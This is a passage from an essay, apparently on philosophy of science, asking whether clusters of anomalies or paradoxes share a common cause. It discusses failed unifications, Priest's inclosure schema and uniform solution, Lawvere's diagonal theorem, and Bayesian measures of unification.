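Some acids did not fit. In 1787 Claude Berthollet found no oxygen in prussic acid, and nobody could extract any from muriatic acid, now called hydrochloric acid. Lavoisier supposed that muriatic acid was a compound of oxygen and an element not yet isolated, which he included in his 1789 list of elements. In 1810 Humphry Davy reported on a green gas that chemists made from muriatic acid and believed to be especially rich in oxygen. Even white-hot charcoal, which removes oxygen from most substances, removed none from this gas. Davy concluded that the gas was an element, chlorine, and that muriatic acid contained only chlorine and hydrogen,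 so an acid did not need oxygen. He had already found oxygen in potash and soda, which are alkalis, the chemical opposites of acids, so oxygen did not always make a substance acidic.

Hydrogen later replaced oxygen as the element thought to make substances acidic. In the 1880s Svante Arrhenius proposed that acids are substances that release hydrogen ions in water. His definition still works for most familiar acids, so Lavoisier was right that they have something in common but wrong that it was oxygen. Later chemists widened the definition, and some substances that now count as acids contain no hydrogen.

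### Farmers, riders and languages

Most of the languages of Europe, Iran and northern India descend from one lost language, Proto-Indo-European. Linguists agree about this, but not about why its descendants spread so far. In *Unification and Surprise*, Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid describe two popular answers. One is that the languages spread with farming, which expanded out of Anatolia from around the sixth millennium BC. The other is that they spread with horse riding, which allowed people from the Eurasian steppe to travel long distances from about 3000 BC. Both answers are attractive because they explain the spread of the languages by another expansion that happened at roughly the right time.

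Castellani and colleagues report that work published in 2023 by Paul Heggarty and others made both answers more doubtful. Heggarty's team mainly compared basic vocabulary in 161 languages, then set the results beside evidence from ancient DNA, although Castellani and colleagues describe the work as genetic. The team placed the family's origin south of the Caucasus about 8,100 years ago. They proposed that some branches spread from there and others much later from a second homeland on the steppe.

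This has not settled the matter. In 2025 Iosif Lazaridis and colleagues argued from ancient DNA that people of the steppe and its southern edge played a larger part. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the other three. At most it suggests that a language family with a single ancestor may have spread for several reasons.

### Could anyone have told at the time?

Each of these proposals relied on an assumption that seemed too obvious to question. Le Verrier took Newton's law to be exact, encouraged by its success with Neptune. Phlogiston and the oxygen theory of acids both relied on the idea that a shared property comes from a shared ingredient. The two accounts of how Indo-European spread relied on the idea that one large spread must have had one main cause.

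People also had warnings well before they had a better theory. Le Verrier stated the best argument against Vulcan before anybody reported seeing it. Chemists had known since the seventeenth century that metals gain weight as they turn into calx. Berthollet analysed prussic acid two years before Lavoisier published his list of elements. Scholars could make two quite different expansions fit the languages, which suggests that a good fit was easy to achieve. Castellani and colleagues similarly argue that the evidence constrained these theories so weakly that a careful scholar could expect to find some unified account, whether or not it was true.

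But successful theories faced contrary evidence too. If the Earth goes round the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift during the year, but astronomers did not measure such a shift until the 1830s, almost three centuries after Copernicus. Anyone who dropped a theory at the first serious contrary evidence would have avoided believing in Vulcan, but would also have rejected Copernicus's theory.

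A better test was whether people could detect the proposed cause independently of the facts it had been invented to explain. Galle found Neptune on the first night he looked. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for half a century without finding it, and nobody ever isolated the missing element in muriatic acid. However, this test takes time, and Le Verrier could not have used it in 1859 to decide whether to start looking. It was reasonable for him to look, since the same method had just worked and checking during an eclipse would be fairly easy. His mistake was to go on believing in Vulcan until he died in 1877, after observers had failed to see it during several eclipses.

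### Facts that became anomalies afterwards

The successes can also mislead, because people often describe them in light of how they ended. In *When Do Anomalies Begin?*, Lightman and Gingerich argue that scientists recognise some anomalies only after a new theory has explained them. Until then, they ignore the facts involved or accept them as the way things are. Lightman and Gingerich call this "retrorecognition" and give five examples.

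The oldest example concerns the planets. Mars, Jupiter and Saturn usually drift eastward against the stars, but sometimes they go backwards for a while, and only when they are opposite the Sun in the sky. Copernicus's system explains why. A planet seems to go backwards when the Earth overtakes it, and at that moment the Earth is between it and the Sun. In Ptolemy's system, where everything circles the Earth, each planet also moves round a smaller circle of its own, and nothing in the geometry ties this motion to the Sun. Ptolemy had to assume that the motions of all three planets were timed to match the Sun's. Astronomers worked with this assumption for some 1,400 years, and according to Lightman and Gingerich even Copernicus did not remark on how odd it was. Gemma Frisius was the first to do so, a generation later.

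The equality of two kinds of mass is a similar case. A body's inertial mass mᵢ determines how strongly it resists a push, and its gravitational mass m_g determines how strongly gravity pulls it. A falling body therefore accelerates at

a = (m_g / mᵢ) g,

and everything falls at the same rate only if the ratio is the same for all materials. Newton was puzzled by this and checked it with pendulums containing gold, silver, lead, glass, sand, salt, wood, water and wheat. In the late nineteenth century Loránd Eötvös confirmed it to within a few parts in a billion. Yet physicists treated the equality as a given until Einstein built his theory of gravity on it. He complained in 1911 that it had found no place in the foundations of physics.

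Naturalists had long admired how well animals suit their surroundings, and took this as evidence of a creator. Darwin drew attention to the misfits. Some geese have webbed feet but rarely go near water, and some cave rats have large eyes but are blind. Many ocean islands had no frogs, yet when people brought frogs to Madeira, they multiplied until they became a nuisance. People already knew about many such cases, but the cases became a problem for the older view only when natural selection could explain them.

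The coasts of South America and Africa look like matching jigsaw pieces, and the match was visible on maps by the early seventeenth century. Alexander von Humboldt suggested around 1800 that the lands had once been joined, and Alfred Wegener argued for it in detail in 1912. Most geologists regarded the fit as a curiosity until the late 1960s, when the theory of plate tectonics explained how continents could move.

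The remaining example comes from cosmology. Ω is the ratio of the universe's gravitational energy to the energy of its expansion. If Ω starts at exactly 1 it stays there, but any small difference from 1 grows as the universe expands. For roughly the first 50,000 years, while most of the universe's energy was radiation, the difference grew as the square of the universe's size, and then for billions of years it grew roughly in proportion to the size. Since the earliest moment that physicists can describe, the universe has grown by a factor of more than 10³⁰. For Ω to lie between 0.1 and 10 today, it must have begun within about one part in 10⁵⁹ of 1. Robert Dicke pointed this out in 1969, but few cosmologists thought it needed an explanation until after 1981, when Alan Guth proposed that inflation, a very brief period of extremely fast expansion, had driven Ω towards 1. Guth still felt he had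 to add an appendix arguing that the problem was real.

Some cosmologists were never persuaded. Margaret Geller objected that there is only one universe, so it makes little sense to ask how improbable its starting conditions were. Later measurements have put Ω very close to 1, as inflation predicts, but they do not answer her objection. If Geller is right, inflation made an ordinary fact look like an anomaly rather than revealing one that people had overlooked.

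Lightman and Gingerich suggest several reasons for late recognition. One strange fact is hard to pick out among thousands, people tend to ignore a problem when they have no idea how to solve it, and scientists are reluctant to give up a framework that works. They don't claim that all anomalies are recognized late. When Ernest Rutherford found that particles fired at atoms sometimes bounced back, physicists soon saw that the existing model of the atom had a serious problem. The five chosen examples show that late recognition affected several of the most famous cases, but not how common it is.

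### Why this flatters the past

When historians list the anomalies that a successful theory explained, the theory has often influenced what they count as an anomaly. Suppose a field has ten recognised puzzles, and a new theory solves four of them and also explains three facts that nobody had found puzzling. A later textbook may well list all seven as anomalies that the theory explained, present them as evidence of how badly the field had needed it, and leave the six unsolved puzzles to other chapters. Someone who had hoped at the start that one idea would solve all ten puzzles would have been disappointed about six of them.

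Late recognition is also encouraging in one respect, because it shows that a new idea can explain more than it was developed to explain. But it does not make the puzzles already on the list more likely to be solved by the same idea.

The paradoxes of statistics, sets and heat are safer examples than Ptolemy's planets, since people published most of them as paradoxes or objections before anyone had a good answer. But people seem to have started treating Simpson's, Berkson's, Lord's and the low-birth-weight paradoxes as one family largely after causal models had explained them. Whitehead and Russell grouped their seven paradoxes in 1910, when logicians still disagreed about how to solve them. That makes their list a much fairer test of whether a perceived cluster has one root. The result was mixed, since logicians resolved the paradoxes about sets but not the liar.

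### Successes without a total

The historian of science Michel Janssen has collected cases in which scientists traced striking coincidences to a single source that would explain them all, which he calls *common origin inference*. In *Cosmic Conundrums, Common Origins, and Omnivorous Constraints*, Duerr and Wolf (2025) list the cases he examines most closely: the Sun-centred planetary system, special relativity, plate tectonics, the early universe, evolution, the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, the extinction of the dinosaurs, and a case from art history.

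This list is impressive, but it includes the subjects of all five of Lightman and Gingerich's examples. In those cases, at least some of the coincidences that now look striking did not seem so to most people until the explanation was available.

Duerr and Wolf object more generally to using such a list as evidence that the method is reliable. They call the evidence meagre and point out that nobody has supplied a base rate, the share of all such inferences that turn out to be right. Eight successes in ten inferences would be excellent, but eight in four hundred would be a success rate of 2 per cent. Janssen's list would look the same in both cases because it leaves out failed attempts.

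The objection is sound about reliability, though Janssen described his work as a programme for further study. He also now sees common origin inferences mainly as reasons to pursue an idea, which is close to what Duerr and Wolf recommend.

Adding Vulcan, phlogiston and the acids to the list would not produce a base rate either. Historians remember these failures because they were instructive or involved famous people. Most wrong guesses about a common cause probably never got beyond a conversation or a forgotten article.

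Some attempts are also still undecided. A hypothetical particle called the axion would explain both what dark matter is, the unseen mass whose gravity holds galaxies together, and why the strong nuclear force obeys a symmetry that physicists' theory allows it to break. Duerr and Wolf report that extensive searches have not found the axion, and they regard inflation too as promising but speculative. Leaving such cases out until they succeed would bias a count of successes in the same way as before.

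### What a fair sample would need

McAllister (2018), in *Using History as Evidence in Philosophy of Science*, explains why a few well-studied episodes cannot settle a question like this. Close study of single cases is a good way to come up with hypotheses, but to test a claim about how often something happens, or whether two things tend to occur together, researchers need to compare cases across a wide and representative sample.

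For clusters of anomalies, this would mean starting from what people wrote before they had a solution, such as old surveys of unsolved problems. Researchers would record each group of problems that somebody thought had a common source, along with the proposed source, even if it is now forgotten. They would then follow every group for the same length of time and count how many of its original problems the proposed source explained. They would also follow problems that people had treated as unrelated, to see whether those took longer to solve.

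Historians have done work of this kind on narrower questions. David Hull, Peter Tessner and Arthur Diamond tested the saying that young scientists accept new theories faster than old ones. They studied 67 British scientists who lived through the decade after Darwin published *The Origin of Species*. Those who had accepted evolution by 1869 averaged 39.6 years old in 1859, and those who had not averaged 48.1. But age explained less than a tenth of the variation, and among those who did change their minds, the older scientists were just as quick. C. E. Perrin studied 69 French chemists who had to choose between phlogiston and oxygen, and he also found evidence against the saying.

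Broader projects have been less successful. In the 1980s a group based at Virginia Polytechnic Institute gathered about 250 claims by philosophers about how science changes and commissioned tests of 32 of them. McAllister considers the method badly flawed, because nearly all the claims were about correlations and the group tried to test them with case studies. He has a similar complaint about the philosopher Larry Laudan, who listed thirteen theories that were successful but, as far as anyone can judge, referred to nothing real. The theories could be exceptions, and Laudan may have picked them for that reason.

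Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, tried to do better with a random sample. He searched two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit", found 1,046 entries and drew 40. Scientists still accept 32 of these, have abandoned 3 (the ether, absolute space and an old theory of how embryos develop) and disagree about the other 5. If the entries were a fair sample of everything scientists have proposed, the share still accepted would probably be between 65 and 90 per cent.

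They probably are not. A dictionary of chemistry mainly explains words that chemists use now, so an idea that failed quickly is unlikely to have an entry. Mizrahi notes that these reference works include some discarded theories, but those are again the famous ones. His sample also consists of single items, such as atoms, enzymes and the ether, so it can't be used to estimate how often a group of anomalies has had a common root, or how many anomalies in such a group one discovery has usually explained.

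## Must paradoxes with the same structure have the same solution?

Without a fair sample of past clusters, nobody can say how often paradoxes with a shared theme have had a common cause. The philosopher Graham Priest offers an argument that doesn't need such a sample. In 1994 he proposed the *principle of uniform solution*, "same kind of paradox, same kind of solution". He argued that the paradoxes of sets and truth share one structure, so Ramsey was wrong to separate them and logicians are wrong to solve them in different ways.

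### One pattern for sets and sentences

Priest calls this structure the *inclosure schema*. In *Inclosures, Vagueness, and Self-Reference* (2010), he describes it using a property φ, a second property ψ, and an operation δ that takes a set and produces an object. There are three conditions:

1. Existence: there is a set Ω of all the things that have φ, and Ω has ψ.
2. Transcendence: if X is a subset of Ω and has ψ, then δ(X) is not in X.
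3. Closure: if X is a subset of Ω and has ψ, then δ(X) is in Ω.

Ω is a subset of itself, so X can be Ω. Then δ(Ω) is outside Ω by transcendence and inside it by closure. An inclosure paradox arises when apparently true principles imply all three conditions.

For Russell's paradox, Ω is the set of all sets that are not members of themselves, δ(X) is X, and ψ is a property that everything has. Let X be any subset of Ω. If X were a member of itself, it would be in Ω, so it would not be a member of itself. So X is not a member of itself, which is transcendence. X is therefore in Ω, which is closure. For example, the set whose only member is the empty set is not a member of itself, but it is in Ω. When X is Ω, the same reasoning shows that Ω both is and is not a member of itself.

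For the liar, Ω is the set of all true sentences, ψ is the property of having a name, and δ(X) is the sentence "This sentence is not in X", with a name for X in place of "X". Suppose X is the set of true sentences in Euclid's *Elements*. If "This sentence is not one of the true sentences in Euclid's *Elements*" were one of them, it would be true, and so would not be one of them. So it is not one of them, which makes it a true sentence outside the *Elements*. This involves no contradiction. But if X is the set of all true sentences, δ(X) becomes "This sentence is not one of the true sentences", which is a form of the liar.

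Priest also fits Burali-Forti's paradox to the schema, with δ producing the next ordinal after those in X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008) does the same for Richard's paradox, where δ produces a decimal that differs from every decimal in X.

### Why Priest accepts contradictions

The usual solutions reject different parts of the schema. Zermelo answered Russell's paradox by denying that Ω exists. It is much harder to deny that the true sentences of a language form a set. Tarski instead denied that the language can define that set, and Kripke weakened the rule that links a sentence's truth to what it says. If the principle of uniform solution is right, solving the set-theoretic and semantic paradoxes in different ways is suspect, however well each solution works by itself.

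Priest accepts all three conditions, and therefore the contradiction. On his view, called *dialetheism*, the liar sentence is both true and not true, and Russell's set both is and is not a member of itself.

In ordinary logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Suppose the liar sentence is both true and not true. Since it is true, either it is true or the moon is made of cheese. Since it is also not true, it seems to follow that the moon is made of cheese. In Priest's logic this last step is invalid, because a sentence that is not true may be true as well. He still lets people reason this way by default, until they run into a contradiction.

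Dialetheism handles the revenge problem better than some of its rivals, because for Priest a revenge sentence is just one more contradiction of a kind he already accepts.

But one can accept the principle of uniform solution without accepting any contradictions. In *The Fallacy in Russell's Schema*, the philosopher Hartley Slater agrees that the paradoxes share a structure and should share a solution, but he rejects the existence condition every time. The phrase "the whole number between 2 and 3" also leads to a contradiction, and everyone concludes that there is no such number. Slater likewise concludes that there is no such thing as Russell's set or the concept "heterological". This is simpler than accepting contradictions, but it is less convincing for the liar paradox, because the liar sentence plainly exists.

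Even a sympathetic reader can doubt that the schema supports Priest's conclusion. In *In Search of a Uniform Solution*, Weber (2021) examines the proposal as a dialetheist and finds that some of the contradictions it suggests would lead to absurdity.

### Is the schema the cause?

Nicholas Smith objected in 2000 that two things can be of the same kind at one level of abstraction and of different kinds at another. Russell's paradox and the liar both fit the inclosure schema, but only the liar is about truth. Priest replied in *On the Principle of Uniform Solution* (2000) that some levels matter more than others. He thinks the right level is that of the paradoxes' cause, and that the schema describes this cause.

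The reply is right that if one mistake produces two paradoxes, correcting it should resolve both. But Priest then has to show that the schema identifies a cause, and fitting the schema is weak evidence of that, because too many things fit it.

Ahmad (2022), in *A Recipe for Paradox*, fits Zeno's paradox of motion to the inclosure schema. Before a runner can cover 100 metres she must cover 50, and before that 25, and so on without end, so it seems that neither she nor anything else can begin to move. Let Ω be the set of all motionless things, and let δ(X) be the heaviest thing outside X. Then δ(X) is not in X by definition, but it is in Ω because, by Zeno's argument, it does not move. When X is Ω, δ(X) is the heaviest moving thing, and it is also motionless. Yet nobody expects a solution to Zeno's paradox to help with the liar paradox.

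Priest had already noticed that one can make any contradiction fit the schema. He therefore requires that the fit also explain why the contradiction arises. This is a reasonable way to exclude Zeno, but people must then understand what causes a paradox before they can use the schema to classify it.

An argument can also fit the pattern without being paradoxical. Let Ω be the villagers who don't shave themselves, and let δ(X) be a villager who shaves exactly the people in X. The reasoning about Russell's set then leads to a barber who both does and doesn't shave himself. Priest can exclude this case because he requires his conditions to appear true, and nobody had a reason to believe that such a barber exists. But that exclusion depends on what people know about villages, since the argument has the same structure as Russell's. Valor Abad argued in *The inclosure scheme and the solution to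 the paradoxes of self-reference* (2008) that fitting the schema is not sufficient for being a paradox. A problem common to all the arguments that fit it could not explain why only some of them are paradoxical. To choose a solution, we also have to consider what each paradox is about and where it occurs.

Emil Badici defended Ramsey's division in the same year. In Russell's paradox, δ applies to the set itself. In the liar, it needs a name for the set, and one set can have many names. "The true sentences in the *Elements*" and "the true sentences in Euclid's most famous book" name the same set but produce different sentences. Always using the alphabetically first name would pick out one sentence, but it is hard to see why such an arbitrary choice would explain the paradox. If names are essential to the liar, it involves language in a way that Russell's paradox does not. The difference is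 real, but it may not affect how the contradiction arises, since any of the names will produce one.

### A different family with a different cure

Ahmad proposes another common structure with three ingredients. The first is a word such as "true", "known" or "provable", which we can apply to any sentence we have proved. If the word applies to a sentence, we can infer that sentence. The second ingredient is negation, or something that works like it. The third is a sentence that applies both to itself.

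"Nobody knows this sentence" is an example. If somebody knew it, it would be true, so nobody would know it, which is a contradiction. Therefore nobody knows it. But this proves the sentence, so we do know it. The recipe also produces new paradoxes, such as one from "This sentence is not undeniable".

Unlike Priest's family, Ahmad's excludes Zeno's paradox and includes Curry's, in which "If this sentence is true, then snow is green" seems to prove that snow is green. Priest denies that Curry's paradox is an inclosure. Ahmad replies that "if ..., then snow is green" behaves almost exactly like "not", which makes Curry's paradox a close relative of the liar. *Inclosure and Intolerance* (2021) offers a complicated way to fit Curry's paradox to Priest's schema, but adds that accepting the contradiction would hardly solve the paradox, because it would still follow that snow is green.

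Ahmad also accepts the principle of uniform solution, but favours changing one of the basic rules for putting proofs together. One candidate is the rule that lets people use the same assumption twice. Curry's argument depends on this rule, because it uses the assumption that the sentence is true once to obtain the conditional and again to satisfy its "if" part. Priest and Ahmad start from the same principle but end up with different logics because they disagree about which structure the paradoxes share.

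### Does the heap belong?

Priest used to think that the paradox of the heap was quite different from the liar, but in 2010 he argued that it fits the schema too. Suppose a row of piles of sand starts with a pile of 10,000 grains, and each pile after that has one grain fewer than the one before, down to a single grain. Let Ω be the set of heaps in the row and, for any set X of those heaps, let δ(X) be the first pile not in X. By definition δ(X) is not in X. But it is a heap, because it is either the first pile, which is a heap, or the pile right after a heap, and one grain makes no difference. When X is Ω, δ(X) is the first pile that is not a heap, and by the same argument it is a heap.

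Priest concludes that at least one pile in the row both is and is not a heap. This solution, like his solution to the liar, involves a true contradiction. But he accepts the liar argument as sound and rejects the heap argument as invalid, because arguments like the latter would prove that old people are young and that red things are blue. His two solutions are therefore only partly alike, so Smith's point about levels of abstraction applies to solutions as well as to paradoxes.

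*Inclosure and Intolerance* raises the further problem that if Priest's solution to the heap is right, the argument that the heap fits the schema is unsound. The weak point seems to be the step from one pile to the next, which can fail on Priest's solution. Priest could answer that the schema's conditions only need to appear true. But then the fit describes how the paradox looks before anyone has solved it, which is a poor basis for deciding what the solution must be.

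### Three heart attacks

Priest has called his principle "little more than a truism" and compared it to a medical rule that if two people have the same illness, it must have the same cause, and doctors must cure both by attacking that cause. Terzian replies that heart attacks can have different causes and need different treatments. One patient's may come from a spasm brought on by cocaine, another's from a torn artery, and a third's from years of smoking and eating badly. One electric shock may be enough for the first patient, while the second may need surgery and a pacemaker, and the third a heart transplant.

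Her more important objection is that a solution to a paradox should be a good theory of the concept involved. Such a theory mainly has to account for the concept's ordinary uses, and paradoxes are very unusual uses. If the concepts of set and truth lead to paradox in similar ways, that is little reason to expect similar theories of their ordinary uses.

Terzian suggests comparing what people want from each theory. She starts with a promising pair, the iterative conception of sets and Kripke's theory of truth, which both build things up in stages. They don't match, because a collection that doesn't form at any stage isn't a set, but a sentence that never gets a truth value is still a sentence. This shows that people need to look for a uniform solution in the theories and can't infer one from the paradoxes. Such a solution may still be possible, since most other pairs remain to be compared.

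### One table for Cantor, Gödel, Tarski and Turing

Mathematicians can say more exactly what several of these arguments have in common. In 1969 F. William Lawvere proved a general theorem in category theory, an abstract theory of mathematical structures. Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, restates it with ordinary sets and functions. It concerns tables whose rows and columns have the same labels. The earlier example of Cantor's method, which paired a with {a, b}, b with {c}, and c with the empty set, gives such a table if row r has a 1 in column x whenever r's partner contains x:

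| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The diagonal from top left to bottom right is 1, 0, 0. If we swap the ones and zeros, we get 0, 1, 1, which stands for {b, c}, the subset that the pairing left out. This sequence can't be a row of the table, because it differs from each row where that row meets the diagonal.

More generally, let E(r, x) be the entry in row r and column x, and let g be any rule for changing entries. The changed diagonal is

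h(x) = g(E(x, x)).

Suppose h is itself a row of the table, with the label r. Then E(r, x) = g(E(x, x)) for every x. If we choose x = r, we get

E(r, r) = g(E(r, r)),

so g leaves this entry as it was. Therefore either the changed diagonal is missing from the table, or there is an entry that g does not change.

Four famous results follow the same pattern:

- Cantor: the rows describe subsets, as in the table above. Swapping 1 and 0 changes every entry, so the changed diagonal is always missing, however large the set.
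- Tarski: the rows are formulas of arithmetic with a blank, such as "_ is even", and every formula has a code number. The entry in row r and column x is the sentence we get by putting the number of x into the blank in r. Let g turn any sentence S into "S is not true". If arithmetic could define truth, the changed diagonal would be a row, and some sentence would be equivalent to the claim that it is not true. So arithmetic cannot define its own truth.
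- Gödel: use the same table, but let g turn S into "S is not provable". Arithmetic can define provability, so this time the row exists, and there is a sentence G that is equivalent to "G is not provable". If a theory proved G, it could also verify that proof and so prove that G is provable, which would make it inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore cannot prove G, although G is true.
- Turing: the rows are computer programs, the columns are their code numbers, and the entry records whether program r ever halts when given the number of x. If one program could always tell whether another will halt, we could write a program that halts on x exactly when program x does not. That program would be the changed diagonal, so it can't exist.

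In *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem*, Higuchi (2025) emphasises how much extra work each application requires. Gödel's result, for example, requires numbering the formulas, showing that arithmetic can describe substitution, and establishing facts about proofs, none of which Lawvere's theorem provides.

The rule g matters as much as the diagonal. "This sentence is true" refers to itself but causes no contradiction, because its rule changes nothing. Ladov (2023) objects that the principle of uniform solution rests on too shallow a diagnosis of what causes paradoxes. According to Surovtsev's *B. Russel, G. Priest and the Principle of Uniform Solution*, Ladov thinks paradoxes need negation as well as self-reference.

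### Two ways out of the same argument

Lawvere's theorem is good evidence against requiring uniform solutions, because it leaves two ways out and each is correct in some cases. In set theory, the changed diagonal is missing from the table, since the sets that are not members of themselves do not form a set. In computing, the changed diagonal can be in the table because the rule leaves one entry, "no answer", unchanged. For example, a program can run program x on the number of x and then give the opposite answer, 0 for 1 or 1 for 0. Anyone can write this program, so it is a row of the table. If we run it on its own number, it never finishes, so there is no answer to reverse.

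Kripke's treatment of the liar resembles the second way out, with "no truth value" as the unchanged entry. Yanofsky shows that revenge sentences cause trouble for such treatments because the sentences use a rule that turns "true" into "false" and both "false" and "meaningless" into "true", which leaves no entry unchanged. The corresponding rule in computing would require a program that can tell when another program will never answer, and Turing proved that no such program exists. Nothing similar seems to rule out revenge sentences in English, because anybody can write "false or without a truth value".

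When paradoxes share a structure, there is good reason to try each proposed solution on all of them. If a solution works for one and fails for another, its supporters should be able to explain why. They can do this for sets and truth, because one can deny that Russell's set exists but not that the liar sentence does. A shared structure also lets people reuse proofs, as the one-word difference between Tarski's rule and Gödel's shows. But it doesn't justify rejecting a successful theory of sets just because nobody has found a matching theory of truth.

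### When nobody can solve the problem as posed

Problems in a cluster may share a solution or need separate ones, but one insight can also prove that none of them has a solution as posed. With the extra work that Higuchi describes, the diagonal argument shows that three seemingly separate aims are impossible: a consistent, checkable list of axioms that settles every question in arithmetic, a definition of arithmetical truth within arithmetic, and a program that decides whether any given program will halt. Yanofsky concludes more generally that "there are really no paradoxes. There are limitations."

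This describes the three aims better than it describes the liar paradox. A formal theory can be limited in what it defines, but English speakers do talk about the truth of English sentences. Yanofsky also admits that Richard's paradox remains, and does not know why.

An impossibility proof applies only to a problem as stated, and a slightly different problem may be easy. No program can decide, for every program, whether it always outputs zero, but a simple one can check whether a program's text contains a particular letter. Arithmetic cannot define truth for all of its own sentences, but a richer language can. *The gate of self-address* (2026) observes that unified treatments like Lawvere's do not identify which subjects allow a procedure that always gives the right answer. A shared impossibility proof therefore explains why all the original aims failed, but people still have to work out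 how much they can achieve for each problem.

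## How strongly does unifying many facts support a theory?

Sometimes one theory accounts for many facts that had seemed unrelated, and most people then find it easier to believe. Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether this reaction is justified. Their debate is about theories that have already been found, so it doesn't address how likely anyone is to find one.

### Consilience and common origins

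In 1840 William Whewell, an English historian and philosopher of science, wrote about *consilience*, which happens when a theory developed from one class of facts also explains a quite different class. Niiniluoto (2016) connects this idea with the common demand that an interesting hypothesis explain several independent phenomena. Whewell's best-known example was Newton's law of gravitation, under which the Sun's pull on a planet weakens with the square of the distance. The law explained Kepler's third law, which relates the size of a planet's orbit to how long the planet takes to complete it. It also explained his other two laws, that the orbits are ellipses and that a planet speeds up as it nears the Sun, although nobody had seen a connection between the three. Whewell thought this gave Newton's theory "a stamp of truth beyond the power of ingenuity to counterfeit".

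Janssen's common origin inferences are a modern version of the idea. In such an inference, the fact that one source would explain a coincidence counts as evidence that the source is real. One of his main examples is Copernicus's system, which explains why the outer planets appear to move backwards only when they are opposite the Sun. It also explains that Mercury and Venus always stay close to the Sun in the sky because their orbits lie inside the Earth's. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre needed a separate assumption for each of these facts.

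Another example is Einstein's special theory of relativity. By 1905 Hendrik Lorentz had a theory in which bodies moving through the ether shrink, and processes in them slow down, by exactly the amounts that prevent anyone from detecting the motion. At 60 per cent of the speed of light, a metre rule would shrink to 80 centimetres, and Lorentz had to suppose that this happens whatever the rule is made of. Einstein explained the same effects by the structure of space and time, so they apply to every rule and clock. The two theories predicted the same measurements, so if physicists were right to prefer Einstein's, they needed a reason other than better predictions.

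Janssen wrote in 2002 that common origin inferences have provided some of the strongest evidence in science. As Duerr and Wolf explain, he thought they justify believing that the facts have one source, but not believing every detail of the proposed source. Copernicus, for example, was right that the planets go round the Sun but wrong to build their orbits out of circles.

### When one fact is a clue to another

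Myrvold (2016), in *On The Evidential Import of Unification*, argues that unification counts as evidence for a theory only if the theory makes one fact informative about another, and that a common origin does not itself provide this support.

His example is a pair of lists, each recording ten coin tosses. Both read HHHTTHTHHT. Perhaps somebody tossed one fair coin ten times and wrote the results down twice, or tossed two fair coins ten times each and made a list for each.

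Whether there was one coin or two, the probability of getting this particular sequence in each list was 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024, so neither list by itself favours either possibility. But if there was only one coin, the second list was certain to match the first, so the probability of the pair was still 1/1,024. If there were two coins, it was 1/1,024 × 1/1,024. The pair therefore favours one coin by 1,024 to 1. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should now be more than 99.9 per cent sure that there was one coin.

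To generalise this, Myrvold measures how informative two facts a and b are about each other by

I(a, b) = log₂ [P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

This is zero if the facts are independent, and positive if learning one makes the other more probable. I(a, b | h) is the same quantity calculated on the assumption that hypothesis h is true. By Bayes' theorem, learning both facts multiplies the probability of h by P(a and b | h) / P(a and b). If we rewrite the top and bottom of this fraction using the definition of I and take logarithms, we get

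support from a and b together = support from a + support from b + [I(a, b | h) − I(a, b)],

where the support from a fact is the logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the probability of h. The term in square brackets is the contribution of unification.

In the coin example, I(a, b) is 10 if there was one coin and 0 if there were two. Neither list on its own supports either hypothesis, so the whole difference in support is 10, which corresponds to a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024, in favor of one coin.

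Copernicus's system gains support in the same way. If the planets orbit the Sun, anyone who has seen Mars appear to move backwards only when it is opposite the Sun can predict that Jupiter will do the same. In the simplest Earth-centred system, we can't infer anything about Jupiter from watching Mars.

But an Earth-centred astronomer can add a rule that all the outer planets move in step with the Sun, and Mars then does provide information about Jupiter. The corresponding hypothesis about the lists is that somebody tossed two coins and the results happened to match. It predicts the two lists as well as the one-coin hypothesis does, so it gains just as much support from them. However, before anyone saw the lists, it was 1,024 times less probable than the hypothesis that there were simply two coins, and the gain only makes up for this. Myrvold therefore thinks the added rule was a weakness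 because it was improbable to begin with. Ptolemy still had a reason to accept it, because he followed Aristotle's physics and believed that everyday experience ruled out a spinning Earth.

### Old facts with a new connection

*Bayesian Unification in the History of Dark Matter* (Allzén, 2025) applies this account to two anomalies that astronomers had known about for years. Galaxies in clusters move so fast that the gravity of the visible matter could not hold the clusters together. In many spiral galaxies, the outer parts orbit about as fast as the inner parts, although they should orbit more slowly if most of the mass is where the light is. In 1974, two groups of researchers argued that each galaxy has a halo of unseen matter, with perhaps ten times the galaxy's visible mass. Such halos would both speed up the outer parts of galaxies and hold the clusters together, so the rotation of single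 galaxies now gave information about the motion of whole clusters.

Neither anomaly was new, however, and this is a problem for any account that relies on Bayes' theorem. If scientists are already certain of a fact, its probability is 1, and updating on it changes nothing. Allzén answers that the facts were old but the connection between them was new. This reasonably describes what persuaded people, but the connection is weaker evidence than the coin tosses because the researchers designed the halos with both anomalies in mind. The real test was whether halos of roughly the same size would work for both, and they might not have. Old evidence poses the same problem for every cluster of known anomalies.

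Cosmologists accepted dark matter more readily than astronomers did, partly because many of them already hoped to find enough extra mass to make the universe "closed". Allzén illustrates the effect with invented starting probabilities of 0.40 for a cosmologist and 0.15 for an astronomer. If the evidence favours dark matter by 4 to 1, these rise to 0.73 and 0.41. The astronomer still thinks dark matter probably does not exist, although both have seen the same facts unified in the same way.

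### Lupus, light and sheer coincidence

In 2004, the philosopher Marc Lange replied to an earlier version of Myrvold's account. One of his examples is a patient, Jones, who has both pleuritis (an inflammation around the lungs) and a rash across the cheeks. Lupus can cause both. *Bayesianism and Explanatory Unification* (Blanchard, 2018) compares this diagnosis with a pair of unrelated diseases, in which flu caused the pleuritis and Bloom's syndrome caused the rash. If we assume that Jones has lupus, learning of the rash doesn't change how likely pleuritis is. The same is true if we assume he has the other two diseases, so Myrvold's unification term is no larger for lupus than for the pair. Yet lupus seems the better explanation, other things being equal.

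Blanchard argues that the advantage was there before anyone looked at the symptoms. Suppose each of the three diseases affects one person in a hundred, independently of the others, and causes each of its symptoms half the time. The probability of having lupus and both symptoms is then

0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025.

The probability of having flu, Bloom's syndrome and both symptoms is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.000025.

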